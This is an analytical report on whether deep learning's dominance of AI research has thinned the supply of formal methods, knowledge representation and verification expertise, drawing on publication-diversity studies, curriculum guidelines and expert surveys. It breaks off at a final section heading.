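# The dominance of deep learning and the supply of formal methods, knowledge representation and verification skills

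## The argument and the skills it concerns

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on data, is the method behind nearly all leading AI systems today. It has drawn much of the field's talent and money since 2012, when a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Some researchers argue that as universities and companies turned to deep learning, fewer people learned three other skills: formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check software and hardware; knowledge representation, which puts facts and rules into logic so that a program can reason from them; and verification, which means proving that a system does what it should. They worry that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, will need these skills and too few people will have them.

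The argument has four premises:

1. AI research is a monoculture. One family of methods, deep learning, takes most of the people, money and attention.
2. The monoculture has reduced the supply of people skilled in formal methods, knowledge representation and verification.
3. Work on AI safety needs those skills.
4. The skills are slow to rebuild.

If all four hold, the field has weakened its own means of making AI safe.

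Different people have defended different parts of this argument. On the first premise, David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy, told the science writer Bennie Mols in 2023 that deep learning "crowds everything else out". On the second, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, observed that companies were moving many engineers with formal-methods expertise to other work, especially AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a reason for the third. Mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do, and formal verification is one way to show that. On the fourth, Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, draws on more than a decade in formal methods to describe mastery as slow and demanding. He expects AI assistance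 to produce fewer people with deep expertise, but also "many more people who know enough to be effective".

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. AI research could be a monoculture while verification skills remain plentiful, if the people who verify software train in other departments and never planned to work on AI. The skills could be scarce, but safety researchers could manage without them by relying on experiments, monitoring and deliberate attacks on their own systems. Or the shortage could be real but brief, if newcomers with good AI tools learn quickly, and the conclusion would then hold for only a few years.

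The second premise also needs a distinction between a relative decline, which is a falling share of a growing field, and an absolute decline, which is a falling number of people or papers. If the number of AI researchers grew tenfold while the number of verification specialists doubled, the specialists' share would drop by four fifths even though there were twice as many of them. Safety work runs short of specialists only if their number falls or grows more slowly than the need for them.

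### Learned behaviour and written rules

In an ordinary program, someone has written down what the machine should do in each situation. A neural network is more like a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes rules for the network, and the regularities it learns are spread across its weights, so an engineer cannot simply read them off.

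Researchers usually find out what a network does by running it and measuring the results. Much of deep learning revolves around benchmarks, which are shared tasks with a fixed dataset and score that researchers use to compare methods. Students in the field become good at assembling data, running experiments and raising scores. Students of formal methods and knowledge representation learn instead to write down exactly what is true, or what must be true, and work out what follows.

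Knowledge representation is the branch of AI concerned with writing facts and rules in explicit logical form so that a program can draw conclusions from them. For example, a hospital's prescribing software might contain two facts, that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that Ana is allergic to penicillins, and one rule, that no patient may receive a drug from a class they are allergic to. The program derives that Ana must not receive amoxicillin, although nobody entered that conclusion. It can also print the steps, so a pharmacist who doubts the answer can find the fact or rule that is wrong.

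The fact about amoxicillin would normally be recorded in an ontology, a formal inventory of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. It would state that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin and that penicillins are a kind of antibiotic. Building an ontology takes more judgement than this example suggests. Its builders must decide, for instance, whether "allergic" means a confirmed reaction or a note that someone once made in a file. The program can apply either definition correctly, but it will refuse different prescriptions depending on which one they choose.

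Planning extends the approach to action. The modeller describes each available action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which hold afterwards. For example, a warehouse robot can pick up a box only if its gripper is empty and it is standing next to the box. Afterwards, the gripper is full. Given a starting state and a goal, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Together, the action descriptions form a small world model, an explicit model of how a system's environment responds to the system's actions.

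Knowledge representation and neural networks were rival approaches within AI to producing intelligent behaviour, and they competed for the same conferences, grants and doctoral students. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that researchers at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, analysed the text of AI preprints and found that deep learning had taken the central place once held by topics in symbolic AI, the tradition that includes knowledge representation, and by older statistical approaches.

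### Formal methods

Formal methods developed mostly outside AI. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, dates the field to the 1960s, when Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, worried about unreliable software, devised techniques for proving programs correct. The preprint server arXiv still has no category for formal methods, and Garavel and colleagues complain that authors must file their papers under logic or software engineering. The two fields overlap, since AI researchers also worked on automated reasoning, but their separation matters for the second premise. Deep learning could displace knowledge representation by doing the same job better, but it was never a substitute for a proof that a railway signal works. Any harm it did to formal methods must therefore have been indirect, by drawing away students, engineers and funds.

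Garavel and colleagues define formal methods broadly, as mathematics-based techniques for specifying, developing and verifying software and hardware. All of them start from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For a single function, the specification usually consists of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. A square-root function might have the precondition that its input is not negative, and the postconditions that its output is not negative and that the output squared equals the input, within a stated margin of error.

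Model checking is one way to check a system against such a statement. The user supplies a description of the system and a property, and the tool explores every state the system can reach. For two trains that share a stretch of single track, the property might be that they never occupy it together. The model checker either confirms this or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends with both trains on the track. The checking is automatic, so the skill is in writing the description. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations, so the modeller has to leave out enough detail for the tool to handle the system while keeping any detail that could reveal a fault.

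Other tools use a solver, a program that decides automatically whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied. To check that a function never returns less than either of its two inputs, the tool gives the solver constraints that describe a failure, in which the result is smaller than one of the inputs. If the solver establishes that no such inputs exist, the property holds for every pair. Solvers can be sensitive to small changes. Donaldson describes proofs that stop working after someone renames an identifier or reorders some assertions, and recalls that his own team, while building a checker for graphics-processor programs, consulted the solvers' developers about which options to set. Much of the skill of using solvers is tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and nobody has fully written down.

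Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) require the most from their users. Traditionally, a person writes the proof with some automated help, and the proof assistant checks every step. This works for arguments far too intricate for an automatic tool, but it can take an immense amount of work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, and Donaldson puts its main proofs at around 165,000 lines of Isabelle, or nineteen lines of proof for each line of code. When its developers added one feature, redoing the proofs took about a person-year. These figures predate AI systems that can write such proofs themselves.

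Accounts differ on how many people ever worked this way. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, describes formal verification as mostly confined to research projects and uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft. Ter Beek and colleagues are more positive, reporting that engineers used formal methods to develop Line 14 of the Paris Metro and that Amazon and the chip-equipment maker ASML also use them. Both accounts can be right if the successes are real but involved few specialists.

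### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. It is strictly a part of formal methods, but it deserves separate mention because proving properties of trained neural networks has become a speciality with its own techniques.

Testing gives weaker assurance than proof. A function that adds two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly six centuries. A tester therefore tries a selection and hopes the rest behave the same way. A proof covers every pair at once, much as a line of school algebra holds for every number. Donaldson quotes Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left.

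An occasional untested failure is tolerable in most software, but less so when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the adversary will look for the cases nobody tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* gives the example of a system that scores 99.9% on a benchmark, where the 0.1% of failures are more informative for a safety claim than the score.

A proof is also limited because it covers a description of the system, and the real system may differ. When Donaldson gave talks about his tool for graphics processors, audiences often asked whether he could trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. A proof about the source code does not rule out errors introduced in translation. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the broader point that there are gaps between the property people care about, the specification, the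 implementation and physical reality, and that each gap is a serious difficulty for formal methods. For AI systems, the gap between the property and the specification may be the widest, since nobody has a formal definition of harm.

Testing has a strong record. Donaldson moved from formal methods to fuzzing, which runs a program on random inputs, because it scaled to software with millions of lines of code and found faults that developers wanted to fix. One of his group's first fuzzing tools exposed more than 50 bugs in compilers. So although proof is stronger in principle, defenders of the third premise also have to name safety problems where testing is not enough and a proof is feasible.

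### Specifying and proving a sorting program

Suppose a program takes a list of numbers and should return it in ascending order. An obvious specification is that no number in the output is larger than one that comes after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification for every input, because an empty list has no two numbers that could be out of order. The proof is short and valid, even though the program is useless.

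A second condition fixes this by requiring the output to contain exactly the input's items. The empty-list program then fails on every non-empty input. The condition must require the same number of copies of each item, because if every number in one list only has to appear in the other, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives the looser version but restricts it to lists without repeated elements, where the two versions agree.

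Proving that a real program meets the repaired specification is a separate task. *Week 9*, a lesson from an online course in Lean, states both conditions in a four-line definition and then proves them for insertion sort, which puts items into place one at a time. The proof uses four lemmas, or intermediate results. Two cover a single insertion, showing that it keeps a sorted list sorted and that it neither loses nor duplicates items. The other two extend these facts to the whole program by induction, which means showing that they hold for the empty list and that, if they hold for a list, they also hold for a list one item longer.

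Someone good at proof looks for the right lemmas, while someone good at specification has to know what the users wanted and tries to imagine a lazy or hostile program that would satisfy the wording. A machine can check a proof far more easily than a specification. As Donaldson stresses, a proof checker will reject a faulty proof but cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and had them write programs together with proofs. When the researchers inspected a sample of the successes by hand, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak. Specifications can also be too strong. In one case from *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiled but that no program could meet, because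 it required 1 to be less than or equal to 0 for a list holding two copies of the same longest string.

The supply of "verification skills" is hard to measure because the term covers both writing specifications and proving that systems meet them, and course titles and job advertisements seldom make clear which is meant. The distinction is important because AI systems now write formal proofs, so a shortage of people who can prove may come to matter less than a shortage of people who can specify.

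## Whether AI research is a monoculture, and how that is measured

The first premise is that AI research is a monoculture, meaning that one family of methods dominates the field. The word comes from farming, where planting a single crop can give large harvests but reduce biodiversity. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, apply it to AI because they think deep learning crowded out other approaches that researchers were exploring in the 2000s.

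Whether AI research is a monoculture depends on how broadly a "family of methods" is defined. If all of deep learning is one family, it is hard to deny that one family dominates. If models that generate text, models that generate images and systems that learn by trial and error are separate families, AI research looks fairly varied. Much of the disagreement between published measurements comes from this choice of definition.

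A field can share a paradigm without being a monoculture. A paradigm, a term Thomas Kuhn made famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), is a shared set of theories, standards and model solutions from which a field's members learn what a good problem is and what counts as solving it. In the 2000s, machine-learning researchers largely agreed that the best program was the one with the fewest errors on a common dataset, but they used several competing kinds of model. A field can also concentrate on one method without much shared theory. Deep learning absorbed much of the field's effort while its theory stayed so thin that Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, compared it to alchemy.

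"Algorithmic monoculture" is the reliance of many users on the same deployed system, which is different from a monoculture in research. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that when employers all rank applicants with one algorithm, hiring can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any single employer's own judgement. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) later put a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concluded that it did not seem grave. Neither result bears on the first premise, because the variety of methods in a research field does not determine the variety of systems in use. A field that studied only neural networks could still supply employers with dozens of systems that make different mistakes.

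### How benchmarks organised the field

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and read archives going back to the 1950s. They also used about 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues to estimate publication rates for research on five approaches between 1993 and 2018. They divide the history of AI into three eras: symbolic AI, benchmarking and deep learning.

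The symbolic era ran from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s, and its leading figures disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy thought it was logical reasoning, Marvin Minsky thought it emerged from many small modules working together, and Frank Rosenblatt wanted to imitate neurons. Experiments could not settle the disagreement because nobody understood the mind well enough and the computers of the time could handle only small, simplified problems. DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid for much of this work with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the results and judged them partly by how nervous the speaker looked. Expert systems, which apply hand-written if-then rules to a store of facts, then attracted heavy investment but disappointed investors, and by the late 1980s the funding had run out.

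In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed awarding grants by competition. Teams would work on the same task, DARPA would score their programs on data the teams had not seen, and the winner would get the money, but every team had to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest, in speech recognition, in 1987. A statistical model from BBN Technologies, of a kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year five more teams entered, and the statistical model won easily.

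DARPA called this arrangement the Common Task Framework, and researchers came to call it benchmarking. A modern benchmark, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it, divides a dataset into training and evaluation sets and ranks the results on a public leaderboard. The same paper credits DARPA with helping to move the field from symbolic AI to machine learning. Academics were also building shared datasets, a habit that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces to a repository David Aha set up as a graduate student, where anyone could download data to test a learning program.

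Koch and Peterson's central claim is that benchmarks let the field agree on progress without settling what intelligence is. Two researchers with incompatible theories of the mind could both accept that one program had transcribed more words correctly than another. But relying on benchmarks also led researchers to neglect merits other than accuracy. Papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show which methods learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced them.

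The emphasis on accuracy took time to produce a monoculture. Through the 1990s and 2000s, data and computing power were scarce enough that several approaches scored about equally well, and fashions moved from decision trees to support vector machines to Bayesian models. That changed after a neural network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Koch and Peterson describe it as nearly the same design as a network from 1989, enlarged from about 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. From 2013, research on neural networks grew rapidly while research on the other approaches stayed flat. Koch and Peterson argue that if a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest project is a small improvement on the current record-holder. They also attribute the shift partly to graphics chips and the wealth of large technology companies.

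Koch's later paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which is what large networks are best at. The networks are also opaque, so reviewers find it harder to judge them by anything except a score.

This account explains the field's narrowing better than it explains how deep learning became accepted. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and credits ImageNet with changing people's minds. A benchmark can thus win acceptance for an unpopular method if the method's strengths raise the score. A proof that a program never enters a dangerous state adds nothing to its accuracy. Mathematical work still has some standing, though. The position paper *Position* (2026) argues that machine-learning researchers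 overvalue "formal guarantees in idealized settings" as well as benchmark results.

The timing also complicates the argument about lost skills. Rule-based AI gave way to statistical methods more than two decades before AlexNet, and most of the methods that declined after 2013 were also statistical, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks. Koch and Peterson's 14 venues include no specialist conference on knowledge representation or formal methods. Their counts are good evidence that deep learning displaced rival methods within machine learning, but little evidence about those two fields, which matter most to the second premise.

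### The effective number of approaches

Counting the approaches in AI research is a poor way to measure its variety, because an approach with three followers counts as much as one with thirty thousand. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, as do economists when they count firms. One solution is the effective number, which is the number of equally popular approaches that would be as varied as the real mixture.

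The effective number of approaches is e raised to the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the field is divided among them. The entropy is the sum of p × ln(1/p) over all the approaches, where p is each approach's share of the field. With four approaches at 25% each, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the effective number is exactly 4. With shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the large approach contributes 0.14 and each small one 0.15, so the entropy is about 0.59 and the effective number about 1.8. All four approaches still exist, but by this measure the field is slightly less varied than one with two equal approaches.

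Another common measure, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squared shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective number of approaches, which is about 1.4 for the same lopsided field because squaring reduces the weight of small shares. Both calculations show a heavily concentrated field. Neither accounts for how similar the approaches are, and both require someone to decide first what counts as a separate approach.

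### Topics on arXiv up to 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, made the best-known attempt to measure the field's variety. They identified roughly 100,000 AI papers among the 1.84 million posted on arXiv up to August 2020. They started with papers that authors had filed under AI, machine learning or neural computing, then added papers from other categories that used the same technical terms unusually often.

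They next ran a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. It produced 750 topics. One of them, for example, contained "proofs", "theorems", "automated reasoning" and "conjectures". The researchers discarded 193 topics, mostly those that appeared in more than a tenth of the papers and consisted of stock academic phrases. They then measured diversity in three ways:

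- Balance measures how evenly the papers are spread over the topics, using entropy and the Herfindahl index.
- Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each one has.
- The Rao-Stirling index combines the two, so a field scores highly if its papers are spread over topics that differ a lot.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly. The researchers repeated the analysis with another definition of AI, with another topic model, and with 1,000 papers from each year so that the recent boom would not dominate the results. They found the same general pattern of growth followed by stagnation and, in some cases, decline.

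On most of Klinger and colleagues' measures, AI research was more diverse in 2020 than in 2012. They interpret the halt in diversity's growth as a narrowing, but it does not yet make the field a monoculture. Their topics also mix methods with applications, so a paper that uses a neural network to read medical scans and one that uses a similar network to recommend films belong to different topics. Deep learning could therefore raise measured diversity by spreading to new uses while it displaced other methods. Better evidence for the first premise is that topics associated with arXiv's AI category, which lean towards symbolic techniques, lost share.

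The researchers also compared companies with universities by repeatedly drawing samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, with and without company authors. The corporate samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, online recommendations and computing infrastructure, and paid less attention to symbolic techniques. A second analysis, which covered 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each had published, found weaker evidence of the same pattern. All twelve estimates for balance and the Rao-Stirling index were negative for companies, indicating less diversity, but only three were more than two standard errors from zero. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were also among the narrowest organisations, though with wide margins of error, so the difference is not simply between companies and universities.

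Concentration may not be a fault, either. OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay on this study, acknowledges that concentration "might simply be making research more efficient" by keeping people out of dead ends. The topic data cannot show whether this is true. They also end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they describe an earlier state of the field.

### Measurements since then

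In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted about 494,000 journal and conference papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are equally common and approaches 1 when one topic accounts for all the papers. Concentration fell until about 2012 and then rose, and the pattern was the same with 100 or 200 topics.

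That puts the turning point about five years earlier than Klinger and colleagues did, perhaps because the two studies covered different papers. About 94% of the AI papers in the arXiv study appeared after 2012, so it has little data on the field before then. The journals that Zhou and colleagues included gave more space to fuzzy logic and expert systems, so their data are more likely to show the decline of older methods.

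In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) labelled 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords until 2022, when the conferences accepted 8,733 papers. By 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 papers did, nearly a fifth. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research is concentrating on fewer themes. The ten topics they expect to surge next, including software agents, video generation and scaling laws, all concern neural networks.

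Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Paper Espresso*, that AI research is "broadening, not converging". They analysed 13,388 papers that users of the website Hugging Face had voted for between May 2023 and April 2026. A language model gave each paper two or three topic labels in its own words. The monthly entropy of these labels stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics, and new labels kept appearing.

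This is weak evidence of broadening. The sample is only the most popular 2 or 3% of arXiv, and the labels are free text, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" count as two topics. Entropy is a logarithm, so small changes in it represent large changes in variety. The monthly values ranged from 6.9 to 8.6 bits, which is equivalent to a range of about 120 to 390 effective topics. When Du and colleagues merged overlapping labels, five topics covered 56% of the papers: large language models, vision-language models, diffusion models, multimodal language models and reinforcement learning.

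Changes in writing style can also distort the result. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers within several sciences before and after 2022. Health and life sciences seemed to become much more uniform, but removing 105 stock phrases eliminated most of the effect. The paper also describes computer science as coalescing around deep learning and generative AI.

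### Whether deep learning is itself diverse

Defenders of the field can reply that the label "deep learning" is too broad to be useful. It covers systems that write text, generate images, control robots and predict the shapes of proteins. New branches also keep forming. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 papers in 2023 and 100 in 2025 on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the procedures inside a trained network. Over the same period, papers on state space models, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, rose from 3 to 42.

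The effective number depends heavily on how finely the categories are divided. In the example with shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, splitting the dominant approach into five equal branches of 17% each raises the effective number from 1.8 to about 7.1, although nobody has changed what they work on. Real studies have the same problem. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 595 papers on reinforcement learning in 2025 under that exact label, and about 1,202 when they included its sub-topics. For any month in the *Paper Espresso* data, the effective number is around 240 with the raw labels but at most about 20 with the merged ones, because there are only about 20 merged labels.

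The Rao-Stirling index reduces the problem by counting similar topics as partly the same. For every pair of topics, it multiplies the two shares by the distance between them, then adds up the results. If the distance is 1 between separate approaches and 0.1 between branches of deep learning, splitting deep learning raises the lopsided field's score only from 0.27 to 0.33, while a field with four equal approaches scores 0.75. But researchers have to choose the distances. Klinger and colleagues inferred them from how often topics appear in the same papers, which is reasonable for mapping research but doesn't measure how different the skills are.

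For the argument about skills, the distance between two approaches is best measured by how much someone would have to learn to move from one to the other. Most branches of deep learning are close together by this measure. A researcher who moves from image generation to language models still assembles data, trains networks and compares scores, and neither job requires writing a formal specification. Neural network verification is an exception, because it is part of deep learning but people who work on it learn to prove things. Apart from that exception, it is fair to treat deep learning as one family. No study cited here gives its exact share of AI research, but the conference and preprint data make it very likely that the share is well over half, so the first premise holds in this sense.

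### Falling shares and falling numbers

A research monoculture can still include many people who work on other approaches. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, split equally among four approaches. If the field grows to 10,000 papers a year and one approach's share falls from 25% to 5%, the number of papers on that approach still doubles, from 250 a year to 500.

Much of the evidence that AI research is narrowing concerns topics' shares of the field. Zhou and colleagues put 34 of their 150 topics in a group whose share was falling. But between 1990 and 2021, the yearly number of conference papers in their data grew eightfold and journal papers eighteenfold, so a topic whose share halved would still have had at least four times as many papers a year at the end. Koch and Peterson's flat lines after 2013 also show a relative decline, and they argue in a footnote that constant output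 in a rapidly growing field amounts to a loss of relevance. That is true of an approach's influence, but it doesn't mean that fewer people know how to use the approach.

There is some evidence that older topics have declined in absolute terms. Khanbayov and Kurban report that paper counts for several traditional language tasks, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to, have levelled off or fallen at ACL, the main conference on language processing. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) finds fewer papers on classical machine-learning topics in 2022–2024 than in 2019–2021, but the training of deep networks is also among its five fastest-declining topics. A topic can also shrink because researchers now work on the same problem under another name. Papers labelled "neural machine translation" peaked at ACL in 2019, and translation researchers may well label their papers "large language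 models" today.

Paper counts are an imperfect measure of how many people work in a field. Zhou and colleagues found that the average AI paper had 2.1 authors in 1990 and 4.2 in 2021. At those rates, the 250 papers in the example would list 525 authors and the later 500 papers would list 2,100, though the same person can be counted more than once. The second premise is about trained people, so it also needs evidence from teaching, doctorates and jobs.

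## What computer science students are taught

If universities teach a skill to fewer students, fewer people can go on to specialise in it, so degree syllabuses are an obvious place to look for the decline claimed in the second premise. The nearest thing to a common syllabus is a set of guidelines for undergraduate computer science that two professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, revise about once a decade. Eaton and Epstein report in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* that research universities, liberal arts colleges and community colleges around the world use these guidelines.

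The latest edition of the guidelines is CS2023, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) helped to write for the first time. Universities do not have to follow it. In *Does every Computer Scientist need to know Formal Methods?*, Formal Methods Europe values the guidelines as a worldwide reference point but thinks probably no university follows them exactly. The guidelines are therefore better evidence of what educators think every graduate needs than of what lecturers teach.

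### Formal methods in the 2023 guidelines

*Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024) divides the subject into 17 knowledge areas and sorts the topics in each into three groups. Every programme must teach the core topics, which need 270 hours in class, or just under seven courses of typical length. The second group contains recommended topics for the areas a programme chooses to pursue, and the third contains electives.

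Formal methods has no area of its own in the guidelines. Ter Beek, Broy and Dongol (2024), in *The Role of Formal Methods in Computer Science Education*, complain that it appears only among the elective topics of two areas, Foundations of Programming Languages and Software Engineering. The first has a unit on formal semantics, which defines mathematically what each construct of a programming language does, and another on formal development. The second has a unit called Formal Methods, but its other units rely mainly on testing. Because the formal methods topics are all elective, a student can meet the guidelines in full without studying any of them.

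The programming-languages committee, however, saw growing interest in proving programs correct and included more on formal methods. But "all of these topics are identified as non-core", so the additions did not increase what students had to learn.

Kumar and colleagues ran 70 surveys in the summer of 2023 to decide which topics belonged in the core curriculum. They asked 182 educators from 30 countries whether every graduate must know each topic. The surveys covered topics that the committees had proposed for the core, so they probably did not include formal methods, which had been elective in the drafts.

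The previous edition, from 2013, had two tiers of core topics. Programmes had to cover all of the first tier and at least 80% of the second. The table compares class hours in the four areas most relevant to this report.

| Knowledge area | 2013, first tier | 2013, second tier | 2023, compulsory | 2023, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 0 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Foundations of Programming Languages | 8 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
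| Software Engineering | 6 | 22 | 6 | 21 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 37 | 4 | 55 | 145 |
| All areas (18 in 2013, 17 in 2023) | 165 | 143 | 270 | no total |

These figures give little support to the idea that deep learning pushed formal methods out of the compulsory syllabus. ACM's *World's Leading Technology Associations Publish Comprehensive Curricular Guidelines for Computer Science* (2024) announced the new edition with a subheading about AI's growing importance, yet AI takes up only 12 of the 270 hours, and machine learning only four. Kumar and colleagues wanted a smaller core to give programmes more room to specialise. Most of Software Engineering, which had 28 core hours in 2013, moved to the recommended group. Any new compulsory subject in 2023 would have had to compete for fewer hours, whatever happened in AI.

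Mathematics gained hours, and deep learning may have had more influence there. The 2013 edition gave 41 hours to Discrete Structures. The 2023 edition gives 29 to discrete mathematics and 26 to probability, statistics and linear algebra, which machine learning depends on. The headings changed between editions, so the drop from 41 to 29 does not show that logic lost time.

Every student still meets some of the ideas behind formal methods. Discrete mathematics includes truth tables, rules of inference, simple predicate logic and proof by induction. Students of parallel computing should be able to write a program that correctly stops once all its simultaneous tasks have finished. Ter Beek and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure a program does this without reasoning about its correctness. But the guidelines seldom ask students to reason this way explicitly, even for the standard algorithms.

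### Knowledge representation in the AI syllabus

The guidelines give less coverage to knowledge representation and more to neural networks. Kumar and colleagues describe the change as "a slight reduction on symbolic methods" in favour of learned representations. They argue for keeping symbolic methods in the syllabus because these can do things that other methods cannot, people use them in practice, and newer systems combine them with learning.

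The unit on knowledge representation and reasoning has one compulsory hour, plus one shared with mathematics, while machine learning has four. A programme that chooses to go deeper into AI adds two hours of knowledge representation and reasoning and six of machine learning.

Little of this time goes to knowledge representation in the sense of stating facts and rules in logic. The compulsory part introduces logical, learned and probabilistic representations together, then covers Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The two recommended hours cover only probability and decision-making. Ontologies, logic programming and expert systems are in a separate unit, and both that unit and the one on planning are entirely elective.

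Students must still learn one related skill, which is to describe a problem by its states, actions and goal, much as a planner needs them. They learn this in five compulsory hours on search, three of them shared with the algorithms area. A graduate who has followed only the compulsory syllabus should therefore be able to set up a puzzle for a computer to solve, but may never have built a set of facts and rules and checked what follows from it.

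The guidelines give limited support to the second premise for knowledge representation. They show that educators gave it lower priority in the compulsory syllabus, where it can never have had much time, since all of AI had ten hours in 2013. They do not show how many students take the electives.

### The opinions of leading specialists

In 2020, Garavel and colleagues carried out the most prominent survey on the teaching of formal methods, for the 25th anniversary of a conference in the field. They invited 170 people from a list of 230 leading figures, and 130 replied, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

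Ter Beek and colleagues quote survey results in which half of the respondents (50.0%) thought that universities gave too little attention to teaching formal methods, and 31.5% thought the teaching received enough attention but was scattered. At most 18.5% could therefore have been satisfied. In answer to another question, 71.5% said that engineers' lack of training held back the use of formal methods in industry.

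A response rate of 76% is high for an online survey, but it does not correct for how the invitees were chosen. Garavel and colleagues selected them for their standing in formal methods, and a survey of the leaders of almost any field might well find a similar majority in favour of teaching more of it. The answers were also anonymous, and the questionnaire did not ask where respondents worked or whether they taught, so nobody can check whether university teachers answered differently from the others.

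Respondents also disagreed about what counts as formal methods. Some included type checking, the automatic check that a program does not, for example, try to multiply a number by a name. Others included only full mathematical proof, so two experts could reach opposite conclusions about how much of the subject the same degree contained.

The survey is still useful as a report from well-informed insiders. Its most informative result may be the 31.5% who objected to how universities organised the teaching, because these respondents had good reason to ask for more teaching instead. Their complaint is consistent with CS2023, which splits the subject between two areas.

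The survey cannot establish a decline, since it asked about attention at one moment. Garavel and colleagues write in their introduction that formal-methods courses are shrinking at many universities, probably because of a reputation for difficulty, but they give no counts there. Enrolment figures or course catalogues from the same universities over twenty years would test that claim much better than opinions do.

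### Estimates of how many people learn formal methods

In *FM4All FME Guidelines for Teaching Formal Methods*, presented for Formal Methods Europe at a conference in May 2026, Petre (2026) estimated that 15 to 25% of universities teach formal methods. They often do so in an optional course, a module within another course or a graduate class. She estimated the share at 60 to 80% among leading research universities and 20 to 40% among middle-ranking ones, while many others teach none. She also estimated that of more than 30 million software engineers, well under 300,000, or less than 1%, can apply formal methods.

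These are rough guesses. Petre's slides give no method for them and no definition of "able to apply". It is unclear whether the 15 to 25% refers to all universities or only to the roughly 75% that, by her estimate, teach computer science. If it refers to all universities, between a fifth and a third of those that teach computer science also teach formal methods.

If the estimates are right, these skills are rare among software engineers, but there may still be enough specialists for AI safety. One database that Petre cites lists about 21,000 universities, so 15 to 25% would be roughly 3,000 to 5,000. If only one engineer in a thousand could apply formal methods, that would still be 30,000 people. Petre's example of strong demand is Amazon hiring 60 specialists. A safety field that needed a few thousand could in principle recruit them from those 30,000, provided they wanted to move.

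The concentration of formal methods teaching in research universities makes it harder to get ordinary programmers to use formal methods. It is less worrying for AI safety research, because students who go on to do research are more likely to have attended a university that offered the subject.

### Whether every student should learn it

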